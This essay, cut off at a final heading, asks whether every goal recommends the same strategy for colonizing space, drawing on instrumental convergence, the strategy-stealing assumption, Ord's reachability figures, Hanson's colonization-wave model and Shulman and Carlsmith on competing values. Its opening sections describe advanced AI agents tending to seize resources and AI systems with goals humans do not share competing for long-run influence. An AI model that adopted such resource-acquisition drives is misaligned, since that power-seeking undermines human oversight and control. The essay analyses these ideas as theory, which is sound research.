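# Whether every goal recommends the same strategy for colonizing space

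## What it means for strategies to be the same

Space colonization on the largest scale would mean settling other stars and, later, other galaxies. Most writers expect a civilization to do this with probes, uncrewed craft that travel to another system, build industry there from local matter and launch copies of themselves. Nobody has built such a craft, but economists, physicists and philosophers have worked out in some detail how settlement might go. They disagree about how much depends on the settlers' final goals, the things they want for their own sake. Some think that any civilization with large ambitions would expand the same way, as fast as it could. Others think that goals affect how fast settlers travel, which dangers they accept, how they treat anyone they meet and what they build when they arrive.

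Suppose two civilizations face the same empty galaxies. One wants as many happy people as possible to exist. The other wants to compute as many digits of pi as possible and does not care about people. An astronomer watching their first probes leave might be unable to tell the civilizations apart, since both need matter and energy and both lose something if someone else takes the galaxies. It is harder to say how many of their other choices would match.

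### The argument for convergence

The case for a match comes largely from two writers on artificial intelligence, who wanted to predict the behaviour of machines without knowing what those machines would be built to do. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, described a set of "drives", tendencies that a sufficiently advanced system will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. Acquiring resources is one. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the general idea the name instrumental convergence: some intermediate aims improve an agent's chances for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The reasoning does not depend on the agent being a machine. For space it runs roughly like this:

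1. More matter and energy would serve almost any final goal.
2. Almost all matter and energy lies far from home.
3. Unclaimed matter goes to whoever arrives first.
4. So nearly every ambitious agent will launch early and travel fast.

The first premise covers more goals than one might expect. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a robot that wants only to win chess games against good players, and notes that it would still benefit from more computers and money. Bostrom goes further and argues that an agent that cares only about its home planet could still use distant matter to build computers that plan the planet's care and defences that protect it. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep checking that it has 32. These benefits are tiny, so the argument works only because the agent needs to use very few resources to get them. Once a probe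 can copy itself, one successful launch is enough to acquire a large part of the universe.

Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent whose final goal might forbid some technology, or one that might fear the technology would threaten its own stability. He argues that an impatient agent, one that discounts future gains exponentially, need not eventually stop expanding, even though the light-speed limit means that its territory can grow only polynomially. His reason is that the resources spent on a probe launched in the far future are discounted by the same factor as the gain. This shows that an agent which finds expansion worthwhile now has no reason to give up later, but not that a very impatient agent would ever begin. The gain comes later than the spending by the length of the voyage, a delay that Bostrom mentions only as "a constant factor". At a discount rate of 1% a year, a thousand-year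 voyage divides the gain by about 21,000, and a million-year voyage divides it by a number with more than 4,000 digits.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts the first premise more generally. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what an agent with randomly selected desires would choose. Gallow finds a bias toward choices that leave less to chance, and another toward preserving one's own desires, but no reason to give better than even odds that such an agent would favour acquiring resources. This does limited damage to the argument above for colonization, because that argument concerns ambitious agents, whose goals more or less by definition grow with the matter available. But Gallow's result casts doubt on how many agents are ambitious in that sense.

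The third premise gives agents a reason to hurry, and Omohundro and Bostrom differ on it. Omohundro relies on it: whoever takes resources sooner can use them for longer and can keep others from using them, so an agent will try to be first into every region. Bostrom describes an agent with no serious rivals, whose probes spread outward from a single planet in a growing sphere. He adds that uncertainty about rivals complicates matters in ways "we do not currently fully comprehend". The complete argument therefore combines Omohundro's competition with Bostrom's probes, which take few resources to send, and neither of them defends the whole of it. It also presupposes defence dominance, meaning that taking a settled system by force requires more resources than defending it. If conquest is easy, an agent gains much less by arriving first.

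### The strategy-stealing assumption

Convergence is a claim about what agents would do, not about who would win. Two civilizations might both launch early and fast, and one might still lose because its goal takes more resources to carry through space.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) addresses this second issue. Suppose AI systems whose goals humans do not share control 1% of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources would then end up serving human ends. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems. If each group gathers influence as effectively as the AI systems do, then by symmetry each should end up with as much. This argument relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy the AI systems could use to influence the long-run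 future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence.

The strategy-stealing assumption is named after a proof in game theory. In certain games the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make an arbitrary opening move and then use the same strategy. The assumption is only that an equally good strategy exists, which doesn't require copying an opponent move for move. A civilization might well still decline to use that strategy if winning galaxies that way meant giving up what it wanted them for.

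"Flexible" influence is influence that its holder can use for any purpose, including one chosen later. Factories that can build anything provide it, unlike factories that can build only pi-computers. Flexibility matters for humans because they do not yet know what they will want in the long run. The assumption is limited to influence, however. In the comments on Christiano's post, the writer Wei Dai separated the claim that humans can capture a similar amount of influence from the stronger claim that this influence would get them a good outcome. Two civilizations could end up with equal numbers of galaxies even if one had little use for its share.

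The symmetry argument comes from Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In her model, *n* players each choose an action and receive a share of a prize. The shares may depend on everyone's actions and on some unknown fact *X* about the world. No share is negative, and the shares always add up to 1, which makes the game unit-sum. The game is also symmetric, meaning that if the players swap places, their shares swap with them, so no player's identity gives them an advantage. Taylor proved that a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, given its opponents' policy, can secure an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k*, whatever *X* turns out to be.

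In the proof, the large coalition splits into *k* − 1 groups, each the size of the opposing coalition. Each group independently draws its actions from the opponents' own policy. By symmetry, all *k* groups then expect equal shares, and since the shares add up to 1, the opponents expect at most 1/*k*. Setting *k* = 100 gives Christiano's example, and *k* = 2 gives two civilizations of equal size, either of which can secure half if it knows what the other will do.

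Small parties get no such guarantee. Taylor also constructed symmetric unit-sum games in which any majority can take almost everything, so a civilization outnumbered 99 to 1 cannot count on getting 1%. The guarantee for majorities is no better than stated. A commenter on her post noted that in some games a coalition with just under two thirds of the players cannot get more than half.

If the game is symmetric but not unit-sum, part of the proof still holds. Each of the 99 human groups still expects as much as the AI, but the total is no longer fixed, so the humans may end up with 99% of a very small total. Suppose the strategy that wins the race burns half of every galaxy to reach the next one sooner. If all hundred groups follow it, the humans hold 99% of what remains and 49.5% of what was there at the start. The economist Robin Hanson calls this kind of waste burning the cosmic commons.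 Payoffs are also not the same as resources. A party that minds destruction less than its rivals do can use the threat of it in bargaining, and a party that wants others to have less may be willing to shrink the total.

Symmetry can also fail. Taylor worried that the best action depends on facts such as location, so a player would have to copy a way of turning its own circumstances into resources, and it is not obvious how to infer this from another player's behaviour. Two civilizations a billion light years apart have this problem. Christiano treated the assumption as something to examine, and most of his post lists eleven ways it could fail. For example, designers may find it easier to build AI systems for goals whose achievement is easy to check, and groups with simple goals may coordinate more easily. Humans also have to stay alive and sane while they compete, which an AI may not need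 to do. When Wei Dai objected that the word "assumption" made the idea sound like a settled premise, Christiano replied that he meant something one would assume for the purpose of an argument.

### How much there is to reach

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates how much is at stake in colonizing space and how fast that total shrinks. He uses the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space is accelerating and distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years. Nothing travels through space faster than light, so a signal that leaves Earth today will never reach a galaxy now more than 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that limit, containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. These galaxies are less than 5% of those that astronomers can in principle observe now.

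Ord calls the region the affectable universe. For craft that travel at very nearly the speed of light, it is also the reachable universe, the set of galaxies they could ever reach if they left now. The distance a craft can cover is proportional to its speed, and volume grows with the cube of distance, so probes that average 10% of light speed would reach a thousandth of the matter, or about 20 million galaxies.

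Delay matters far less than speed. About three of the 20 billion galaxies now within reach become unreachable every year, so waiting a million years loses roughly 0.02% of the total, and waiting a billion years loses about 20%. A civilization starting from Earth would be confined to the Local Group, the 55 galaxies that gravity holds together around the Milky Way, only after some 150 billion years. Ord asks whether there is cause to rush and answers "Not really", because a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the speed of the craft, the chance of success or the use made of each galaxy by one part in 5 billion. For a civilization alone in its region, physics therefore gives a strong reason to travel fast but almost none to launch early, so the convergence argument has to rely on rivals or impatience to justify an early launch.

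A craft that must return or send a report home can travel at most half the full distance, about 8.2 billion light years, and a sphere of that radius holds around 2 billion galaxies. Settlers farther out can never report back to the civilization that sent them, and over billions of years their values may drift far from its own.

All of these figures depend on dark energy, the unexplained component that drives the acceleration, behaving as it does in the standard model. If the acceleration is not real or does not last, the number of reachable galaxies has no finite limit, though Ord expects that a civilization would then eventually meet others in every direction. If dark energy is stronger than in the standard model, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, and patience would be a much worse strategy.

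### Five choices

"The same strategy" could refer to any of five decisions, and an argument that settles one of them may leave the others open.

1. **Whether to expand.** Convergence has its best case here, because a self-copying probe costs so little. The likely exceptions are agents that discount the future steeply and agents whose final goal tells them to leave the rest of the universe alone.

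2. **How fast.** This covers both the launch date and the speed of travel, which, as Ord's figures show, can come apart. It also covers how much of each settled system goes into launching the next wave of probes.

3. **At what risk.** Speed is dangerous. The energy of a collision with interstellar dust rises with the gamma factor, 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), which also measures how much energy a craft needs as its speed *v* nears the speed of light *c*. Launching before the technology is ready, or before a civilization is stable, carries dangers of its own. Two civilizations could agree on the odds and still disagree about whether to take them, if one would gladly stake its home galaxy on a fair chance of three more and the other would not.

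4. **How to treat others met on the way.** Omohundro's list of ways to get resources that somebody else holds runs from trade through theft to murder, and in every case the other party matters only as an owner. Ord raises a different possibility, that meeting life would change a civilization's ambitions. Settlers who set out to fill a barren universe might turn to stewardship if they found it full of simple organisms, or to conversation if they found minds. The pi-calculators would presumably do neither.

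5. **What to do with settled systems.** The two civilizations differ here by construction, since one builds homes and the other builds computers. What is uncertain is how soon the difference shows. If every settled system can serve as a launch site first and turn to its final use billions of years later, the two could look identical at the frontier, the outermost region their probes have reached. If the happy people have to live there from the start, they draw on the same energy that the next probes need.

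## Hanson's colonization wave and selection for speed

A colony that spends energy on its own inhabitants sends out its next probes later. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson built an economic model of how such delays add up over many generations. He argued that if a wave of colonization has been spreading for long enough, the colonists at its edge will be the ones who expand fastest, whatever everyone else preferred. He wanted a prediction that didn't depend on guesses about the psychology of advanced civilizations, which he thought astronomers had been making. Some assumed that life fills every niche it can reach, and others that only peaceful societies with stable populations last long enough to cross the galaxy.

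### The model

Space in the model is nearly empty apart from scattered "oases" such as stars. A probe, which Hanson calls a seed, lands at an oasis and grows a colony, and the colony then launches more seeds toward oases farther out. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so the first seed to land keeps the site. Four quantities determine how well a line of colonies does:

- *R*(*s*) is the resources a colony has for making seeds after growing for *s* years.
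- *C* is the cost of launching one more seed.
- *A*(*x*), the mortality factor, is the number of seeds a colony must launch for one, on average, to survive a flight of *x* light-years.
- *G* is generational growth, the number of seeds that one successful seed goes on to deliver to the next region out.

They are related by *G* = *R*/(*C*·*A*). A colony can launch *R*/*C* seeds, and one in *A* survives. If seeds fly at speed *v*, the time from one landing to the next is *T* = *s* + *x*/*v*, and the lineage advances at an average speed of *x*/*T*. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) derives the same speed for a settlement front, except when probes are so slow or launches so rare that the stars' own motion carries settlers outward faster than their probes do. In that case, the colonists' strategy no longer determines how fast the front advances.

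Suppose each colony at the edge of the wave founds two new ones. Its descendants double in number every generation, so they could grow more slowly without dying out. Some could launch a little earlier with fewer seeds, or send seeds a little farther and lose more of them. As long as *G* stays above 1, these faster lineages still grow, and they pull ahead of the others to become the new frontier. This continues until no lineage can go any faster without dying out, so a stable frontier moves at the highest *x*/*T* available subject to *G* ≥ 1.

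At that maximum, *G* normally equals 1, which means that on average only one of the seeds an oasis launches survives to found a colony, whether it launched ten or ten trillion. Frontier colonists will also accept far fewer seeds in exchange for hardier ones. If the risk per light-year is constant, a seed that is twice as hardy faces half that risk, and the effect compounds over the flight. If one plain seed in a trillion would arrive, one in a million of the hardier kind will. A trillion plain seeds therefore found as many colonies on average as a million hardier ones, or a thousand that are twice as hardy again.

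### An example with chosen numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that a colony's resources grow by 1% a year and seeds run a 0.1% risk of loss per light-year. Each hop covers 1,000 light-years at 0.9*c*, and building one seed takes 1,000 times the resources a new colony starts with. Over 1,000 light-years the mortality factor is about 2.72, so the colony needs 2,720 times its starting resources to land one seed on average. Growing that much at 1% a year, compounded continuously, takes about 791 years. The flight takes another 1,111 years, so the wave moves at about 0.526*c*.

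If a second lineage diverts half of its resources to another purpose, such as happy lives or digits of pi, it has to double its resources once more before launching, which adds 69 years per hop. A third lineage diverts only 1%.

| Share diverted | Stay (years) | Years per hop | Speed of the wave | Distance behind after a million years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 791 | 1,902 | 0.526*c* | – |
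| 1% | 792 | 1,903 | 0.526*c* | about 280 light-years |
| 50% | 860 | 1,971 | 0.507*c* | about 18,500 light-years |

The lineage that diverts half loses only about 35 light-years on each hop, which random differences in launch dates and flight times could easily hide. It falls one full hop behind after 28 hops, or about 54,000 years. By the end of a million years, other colonists reach the best oases in its path tens of thousands of years before it does. The lineage that diverts 1% is still within a third of a hop of the leaders, because growth is exponential and a small diversion therefore causes very little delay.

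The hop length of 1,000 light-years is an assumption, and colonists who cared only about speed would choose longer hops. With steady growth and a steady risk, longer hops always make the wave faster, because the lineage spends resources on launches less often. With hops of 10,000 light-years, the same colonists would stay 1,691 years at each oasis and the wave would move at 0.781*c*. Hanson found that with a constant risk per light-year, the frontier can settle on a best hop length only if colonies wait to launch until their growth is slowing. For 1,000 light-years to be the best hop in this example, growth would have to fall by launch to about an eighth of its average over the stay.

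The same condition implies that the first colonists, if they already have the preferences that selection will later favour, should not leave their solar system in earnest until growth there slows. Human economic growth has so far tended to speed up, so a civilization set on winning the race might stay home for quite a while. Hanson offers this tentatively. His model holds technology constant, which is a reasonable simplification for a wave that has long been under way but a poor one for a civilization preparing its first launch.

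### The rush behind the frontier

Chance delays put many colonists behind the leading edge even when they use the best possible strategy, and more of the oases ahead of them are already occupied. Hanson assumes that they keep their ancestors' preferences and works out how they would adapt. They stay longer at each oasis, settle for poorer sites and, if seed hardness is fixed, send out more seeds at lower speeds. They are still in a hurry and won't tolerate growth below a certain rate. If a launch reduces an oasis's growth rate, the remaining colonists want to leave as soon as possible.

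The "burning" in the title refers to the colonization wave's use of resources, which Hanson compares to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves most of the slow-burning trunks. In a mailing-list post, *Burning Cosmic Commons* (1999), he explained that the fuel is whatever lets a seed grow quickly into a new launch site. If comets served better than asteroids, a passing wave would leave systems with many asteroids and few comets. Most starlight and most of the mass of stars might remain, since large projects to collect them could take too long to be worthwhile. Hanson therefore argued that a wave might already have passed through our part of the galaxy and left little for astronomers to notice.

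So the racers leave some of the commons unburned, at least when they take only the easily used matter. Slower waves could follow and live on what remains. A second wave from the same origin would reach less than half the first wave's volume if it moved at less than 79% of the first wave's speed. How much a slower civilization loses also depends on its goal. If it wants starlight, it may find plenty left, but not if it wants the same matter as the racers.

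### Selection and advice

The model does not show that racing is a good idea. Suppose a thousand lineages leave one star. After a few hops, 999 stop because they have all the room they want, and the remaining one keeps going as fast as it can. A million years later, every colony at the frontier descends from that one lineage. An astronomer who could see only the frontier might conclude that every ambitious goal recommends racing, even though the goals of 999 of the 1,000 lineages recommended stopping.

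Hanson accepts this, noting in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that a colonist might decide winning the race isn't worth what it takes and be happy to lose. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), a paper he co-wrote, calls individual motives "mostly irrelevant" to selection of this kind. Instrumental convergence is the stronger claim that most of the thousand lineages would find racing worthwhile given what they want. A uniform frontier is no evidence for it, since selection would produce one whether or not the claim is true.

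The 1998 paper's argument does not fully support its conclusion that frontier colonists will "primarily value whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge". Selection at the frontier acts on what colonists do. Someone who races now in order to build happy societies later moves just as fast as someone who races for its own sake, provided that keeping the later plans takes almost no resources. Carl Shulman has replied along these lines, and *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, an essay on selection among colonists' values, calls his reply thought-provoking but far from unassailable. The two kinds of colonist would act differently only after falling behind, when the one who values racing for its own sake would keep chasing the frontier and the other would stop to build.

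### How much values must vary

If every colony ran on the same instructions and copied them without error, no faster variant would appear, and the frontier would move at whatever speed the founders chose. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* therefore treats an early lock-in of values as the end of selection within a civilization, leaving only selection between civilizations. Machines could avoid copying errors more easily than animals can, because they can compare redundant copies of their instructions and correct the errors.

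Values can also vary too much for selection to favor speed. The argument in Hanson's 2008 essay requires personalities stable enough that the descendants of fast colonists tend to be fast as well. If each generation's preferences were unrelated to those of the last, a fast lineage's lead would be of little use in predicting how its next colony would behave.

Biologists have observed the mechanism in animals. In *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, Ochocki and Miller (2017) let bean beetles spread through uniform artificial landscapes. In some populations they disrupted spatial sorting, in which the animals that travel farthest gather at the front and breed with one another. After ten generations, populations with sorting intact had spread 8.9% farther than the others, and their progress was 41 times as variable. This is good evidence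 that a moving front can select for speed within a few generations when the relevant traits vary and offspring inherit them. It doesn't show that colonies of machines would meet those conditions. Beetles also can't foresee the process and choose to prevent it, as colonists might.

A little variation of the right kind may be enough. *The Great Filter* (Hanson 1998), an essay on why nearby space looks lifeless, argues that a few willing colonists can fill a niche even if everyone else stays home. In the 2008 essay, Hanson suggests that one or two founders who want to win at any cost would be enough, given enough generations. But if the founders' values never change, the frontier can move no faster than the most eager founder would, which might still be fairly slow.

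*Against the Empire* (2008) argues that interstellar expansion should not be the default hypothesis. It claims that expansion will never be cheap under known physics, and that the record of colonization on Earth, mainly by Europeans, suggests the costs outweigh the benefits. On this view, Hanson's scenario comes from modelling civilizations on empires. The argument about a few willing colonists answers part of this objection, since they could leave even if the majority had no interest in expanding. But they would face the same high costs, and they could not start a wave if only a whole civilization acting together could afford a launch.

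### How many generations there are

In the worked example, the frontier passes through more than 500 generations in a million years, enough for a 69-year delay to matter. If it took three very long hops instead, a delay of the same size would be negligible. The number of generations depends on how far a seed can travel before it has to stop. Hanson's 2008 essay assumes that no seed can reliably and rapidly cross a million light-years in one voyage, so the quickest way to go far is to stop often. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) contrasts this with long-range settlement, which needs only a few generations.

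Selection for speed could continue even during long voyages. The forum post *Relativistic Colonization* describes hypothetical craft that gather matter and copy themselves without stopping, so that many generations compete during a single crossing. The burning could then be worse than in Hanson's model, because the leading craft would throw much of the matter they meet backward as exhaust. A commenter objected that a craft must bring whatever it collects up to its own speed, which takes a huge amount of energy. The post's author agreed about the energy required but thought that rare stops for fuel could keep the average speed above 0.9*c*. Neither worked out the energy budget needed to settle the disagreement.

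Selection can also favour conserving resources if colonization is slow. *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (2013) simulates the Milky Way, giving each civilization a random strategy between two extremes borrowed from biology. "Parasites" use up their surroundings and move on, while "mutualists" look after theirs. Mutualists did better unless interstellar travel was fast enough, in which case parasites eventually won. Using up local resources is an advantage only if a civilization can reach new ones in time. The paper expects mutualism to dominate in practice because the speed parasites need takes so much energy per ton. That prediction depends on what technology can achieve, and Hanson's model, which assumes mature technology, would presumably imply the opposite.

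### Whether anyone can control the colonies

The third condition is that colonies can act independently on their own preferences. The 1998 paper assumes this, while the 2008 essay makes the outcome depend on how well people coordinate during one crucial era. At one extreme, Hanson imagines a strong central government that keeps every colonist's personality close to a standard for a million years. Expansion would then be slow if the standard colonist wanted it to be.

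The crucial era begins when competitive interstellar colonization first becomes possible. While the home system is still growing or innovating rapidly, it can send richer and more advanced forces after any colonists who break the rules. Once growth and innovation slow, later expeditions lose that advantage. The frontier keeps moving away, orders travel no faster than light, and colonists can dodge long-range weapons by moving unpredictably. Hanson thinks that if enough colonists with varied personalities are far enough out by then, nobody can restore control. Sandberg, who is more doubtful that expansion would waste much, likewise warns that good ground rules must be in place before colonies lose contact.

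The result about waiting implies that colonists with the selected preferences would hold off until growth at home slows, which is when a government's power to punish them begins to fade. A government that wanted to keep control would therefore have to act well before the serious racers appeared.

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson later suggests that a future world government could ban interstellar colonization beyond some manageable limit, because independent colonies would undo its rules on population, competition and changes in values. He also thinks such a ban would be hard to sustain, since it would fail if even one group got away and kept expanding. The 2021 paper allows that the chance of any one civilization falling into sustained rapid expansion may be tiny. If so, expanding civilizations could still exist somewhere in a very large universe, but our own descendants would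 be unlikely to produce the frontier Hanson describes.

Control could change the result even if it didn't cover everyone. Soon after Hanson circulated the first draft, Wei Dai suggested that large coordinated regions would face pressure for speed only at their borders and could leave their interiors more or less untouched. In a mailing-list message of March 1998, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for very long, but said it would take a model to find out. The finished paper left coordination among colonies for future research.

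Hanson was only modestly confident in the whole scenario, giving it at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants a million years from now.

### Colonists who stay behind

In the 1998 paper, the region behind the frontier is nearly empty because everyone in it wants to leave. The 2008 essay revises this. A lineage can divert a tiny share of its resources at oases far behind the frontier and stay competitive for a long time, as the 1% row in the table above suggests. If some colonists remain at every oasis after the seeds have gone, all the oases soon become well developed. If colonists remain at only a few, they can later resettle the neighbouring oases.

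Hanson's stragglers have a loose parallel in biology. *After the games are over* reports that animals' tendency to disperse weakens once a range expansion has passed, and attributes this to trade-offs with other traits. The stragglers may likewise stop behaving as if they were at the front once selection for speed no longer acts on them.

The 2008 essay also assumes defence dominance for any oasis that is even moderately developed, although long-range weapons might be able to destroy it. The first colonists to stay at an oasis can then keep it indefinitely, so what fills the interior depends on who stayed. Selection has little effect on this because it works only weakly against leaving a few colonists behind, and Hanson calls the resulting choices "somewhat arbitrary". If a tenth of the frontier lineages left gardeners at every oasis they used and the rest left nobody, those lineages would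 be a small minority at the frontier but could end up with almost everything behind it.

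## Colonists who want happy lives against colonists who only want to spread

Hanson's gardeners win territory by staying behind while others race on. A civilization that wants to fill the universe with happy people could instead race as hard as anyone and start creating those people only when the race is over. In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, Carl Shulman (2012) argues that it would lose almost nothing by doing this. He imagines two neighbouring civilizations that begin colonizing an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians (from a Greek word for flourishing) want to turn star systems into large numbers of people with rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and the systems they settle contain little welfare, or more misery than happiness.

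Shulman expects the Eudaimonians and the Locusts to split the reachable universe almost evenly. An even split with nothing wasted would be half as good as the Eudaimonians having all of it, so what they do matters much more than it would if the Locusts were bound to take nearly everything.

### What a purpose weighs

A self-copying probe already has to carry an AI that can run a colony, star charts and a library of technology, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman guesses that instructions to build happy societies later would add about a billionth to that data. Engines, factories and shielding would far outweigh the data, so he supposes that the instructions might slow the probe by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had gone 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind, a distance light crosses in less than four days.

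These numbers are guesses, so we should check how much an error would matter. Suppose the two home stars are 10 light-years apart, both civilizations launch on the same day, and chance plays no part. If the Eudaimonians are slower by a fraction *ε*, they arrive first everywhere within a sphere about 5/*ε* light-years in radius, with their home star just inside its edge. The Locusts arrive first everywhere outside it. If *ε* is a trillionth, the radius is 5 trillion light-years, about 300 times as far as any craft leaving now could get, and the Eudaimonians win 49.9% of the reachable galaxies. At a ten-billionth, they win 44%. At a billionth, the Locusts surround them and they win less than 3%.

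By this calculation, little would change if Shulman's guess were a hundred times too low, but a lot would if it were a thousand times too low. His conclusion is much stronger once chance is included. A civilization slowed by a billionth is only about 10 years late after 10 billion light-years. Shulman expects uneven distances between stars, meteorite impacts and radiation from supernovae to matter far more than the weight of the instructions. If these shift arrival dates by a thousand years or so in either direction, each civilization has a nearly equal chance of reaching a given galaxy first. The handicap would have to be closer to a ten-millionth, a hundred thousand times Shulman's guess, to make much difference.

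All this depends on the race ending. Shulman agrees that if unclaimed resources were endless in every direction, any handicap would eventually be too great, because faster probes would enclose slower ones. The accelerating expansion of space prevents this by putting distant galaxies out of reach, which also limits how long Hanson's selection for speed can operate. If the acceleration stopped, the Locusts would win in the long run, though a civilization slowed by a trillionth would still have its sphere of 5 trillion light-years.

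### Remembering to stop

Suppose a copying error deletes the Eudaimonian instructions from one probe. The probe becomes only about a trillionth faster, so selection hardly favours it. The loss only matters much later, when the probe's descendants hold galaxies and have no reason to do anything with them except launch more probes. If one copy in a hundred permanently lost the instructions, fewer than 1% of lineages would still have them after 500 generations. With a loss rate of one in a million, 99.95% would still have them.

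Shulman expects such errors to be very rare because machines can correct them. That seems right for stored text. But an AI that keeps learning for billions of years might come to interpret the same text differently, and error correction would not prevent that.

In the comments on Shulman's post, Hanson accepted much of the argument. He agreed that a group with a large share of the early frontier could end up with a large share of whatever resources remained unburned. But the group would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else at first, and use its oases only once they were too far behind the frontier to make a difference there. He wrote that this takes "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

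Hanson's version of the plan involves less waiting than Shulman's. Shulman has the Eudaimonians wait to build happy societies until their probes reach the most distant accessible galaxies. In Hanson's version, each system can switch to its final use as soon as it can no longer help the frontier expand, so happy societies near home could begin billions of years earlier.

A Eudaimonian probe aims for happy lives from the start, and it races because racing leads to more of them. The plan therefore doesn't require dictating a change of values to beings so far in the future, an idea another commenter thought bizarre.

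Deciding what the instructions should contain is harder. When a reader asked whether "maximize welfare" was easy to program, Shulman replied that choosing a payload is a separate problem from encoding it. His post also suggests that the probes could carry an order to obey later instructions sent out behind the frontier. The Eudaimonians could then launch before they had worked out what a happy life is, but they couldn't delay indefinitely. By Ord's figures, a message sent a billion years after the launch would never reach about a fifth of the galaxies that the probes could reach. There is also a risk that the probes might obey forged instructions.

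A sceptical commenter asked why anyone would add a payload that brought them no personal benefit. Shulman thought the incentives favoured the Eudaimonians, who want happy lives, because the first launches would take a huge mobilization of resources and spreading for its own sake would attract little support. Colonies with a purpose beyond spreading could offer their backers defence and scientific information. Those within our galaxy could also send back matter on slow orbits over many millions of years.

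The argument applies to any civilization whose payoff can wait, even one that wants digits of pi rather than happiness. Such a civilization can copy the racer until the race ends, but one that wants every settled system to be beautiful from the day it arrives cannot. Waiting also doesn't help with harm done during the race. The same commenter worried that the probes themselves might be sentient and would feel something like starvation when they ran out of energy. Shulman replied that probes and launch sites would devote little of their mass to computation, so even very unhappy control systems would matter little compared with the societies built later. The commenter conceded that this was probably right, provided that those societies turned out well.

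### Burning that pays for itself

A slightly heavier probe would be a minor handicap for the Eudaimonians, the colonists who want happy lives. They would be at a much bigger disadvantage if they had to destroy the star systems they hoped to use in order to keep up with colonists who only want to spread.

Shulman expects Locusts who fall behind the frontier to try almost anything. They might take apart whole solar systems to build rockets with a 1 in 10 trillion chance of catching up, or dismantle clusters of galaxies to build telescopes and send advice that would briefly make the leaders a trillionth faster. The Eudaimonians would do some of this too, but they would burn a galaxy only if that gained them more than one galaxy's worth of resources elsewhere, which they could later turn into worthwhile lives. As the universe filled up, they would have less left to gain and could cut back, and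 they would have no reason to burn the last galaxies they reached.

Joe Carlsmith (2025) is less confident that good values would compete successfully. In his talk *Can goodness compete?*, he separates two problems that he thinks people often confuse. The first is a negative-sum race, in which competition leaves everyone worse off than some available alternative. Two countries that build up arms because they fear each other are in such a race, and so are colonists who waste resources on speed when all of them would prefer to go slower. These races are hard to stop in practice, but all the parties want them to stop, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that advanced civilizations could agree to do so.

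In the other case, one side has an advantage because of what it values. Carlsmith's main example is a Locust that arrives in a galaxy and burns it as fast as possible to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximizer would think this crazy, since it needs the galaxy to make paperclips, so it could agree with the Eudaimonians that neither would burn galaxies this way. The Locust would refuse because it has no other use for the galaxy. Carlsmith concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false when the rival is a Locust.

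Shulman's and Carlsmith's Locusts differ slightly. Shulman's want to expand, and once there is nowhere left to go, they have no particular reason to destroy what lies behind them. Carlsmith's also want to consume resources for the sake of it, so they would keep doing so after the race to expand was over.

### How much further a Locust would go

Carlsmith's example seems to contradict Shulman, who thinks the Eudaimonians would burn too. Whether it does depends on how many galaxies colonists gain by burning one. If the next galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away, about the distance from the Milky Way to Andromeda, a probe near the speed of light arrives about 25,000 years sooner by going 1% faster. If that lead decides only who gets the next galaxy, a paperclip maximizer is right to refuse, since it would give up one galaxy to gain at most one. But the lead carries over to all the galaxies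 beyond it. Early in the race that could mean millions of galaxies, so the paperclip maximizer should burn the first one. It should refuse near the end, when there are no more galaxies beyond the next one.

Carlsmith's example describes the late stages of a race better than the early ones, and it is compatible with Shulman's argument. Locusts differ from other colonists only in their willingness to burn more resources than they gain. A Locust, unlike a Eudaimonian, will burn a galaxy to win a tenth of another one.

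This difference could have a large effect. Suppose the Locusts hold 1,000 galaxies and the Eudaimonians are on course to reach 1,000 others first. If burning a galaxy wins a tenth of a galaxy on average, the Locusts can burn their 1,000 to take 100 of the others, burn those to take 10 more, and so on, for a total of about 111. If burning a galaxy wins half a galaxy, they can take all 1,000 the same way. The Eudaimonians would not benefit from responding in kind in either case.

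Shulman's examples, with their odds of 1 in 10 trillion, imply that these extra gains would be negligible. Carlsmith's 1% would be a big gain if the Locusts could repeat it at every galaxy. In a race between neighbours 10 light-years apart, a 1% speed advantage held throughout would confine a civilization that never matched it to a sphere only about 500 light-years in radius. Neither writer calculates how much speed burning a galaxy would add. Carlsmith says he is not an expert in the physics, and that some people he knows are optimistic because probes would reach a maximum speed anyway. Their optimism has some basis, since a probe already going faster than about 99% of the speed of light cannot go 1% faster.

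Even when matching the Locusts is worthwhile, the Eudaimonians lose galaxies where happy people could have lived, which is no loss to the Locusts. Suppose every galaxy that launches probes has to burn to keep up. If each one launches to ten others, only a tenth of all galaxies launch probes, and the other nine tenths are available for happy people. If each launches to just one other, almost nothing is left. In both cases the two civilizations could win equal numbers of galaxies, as the strategy-stealing assumption says, but only the Eudaimonians would care what condition those galaxies were in.

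### Whether defence settles it

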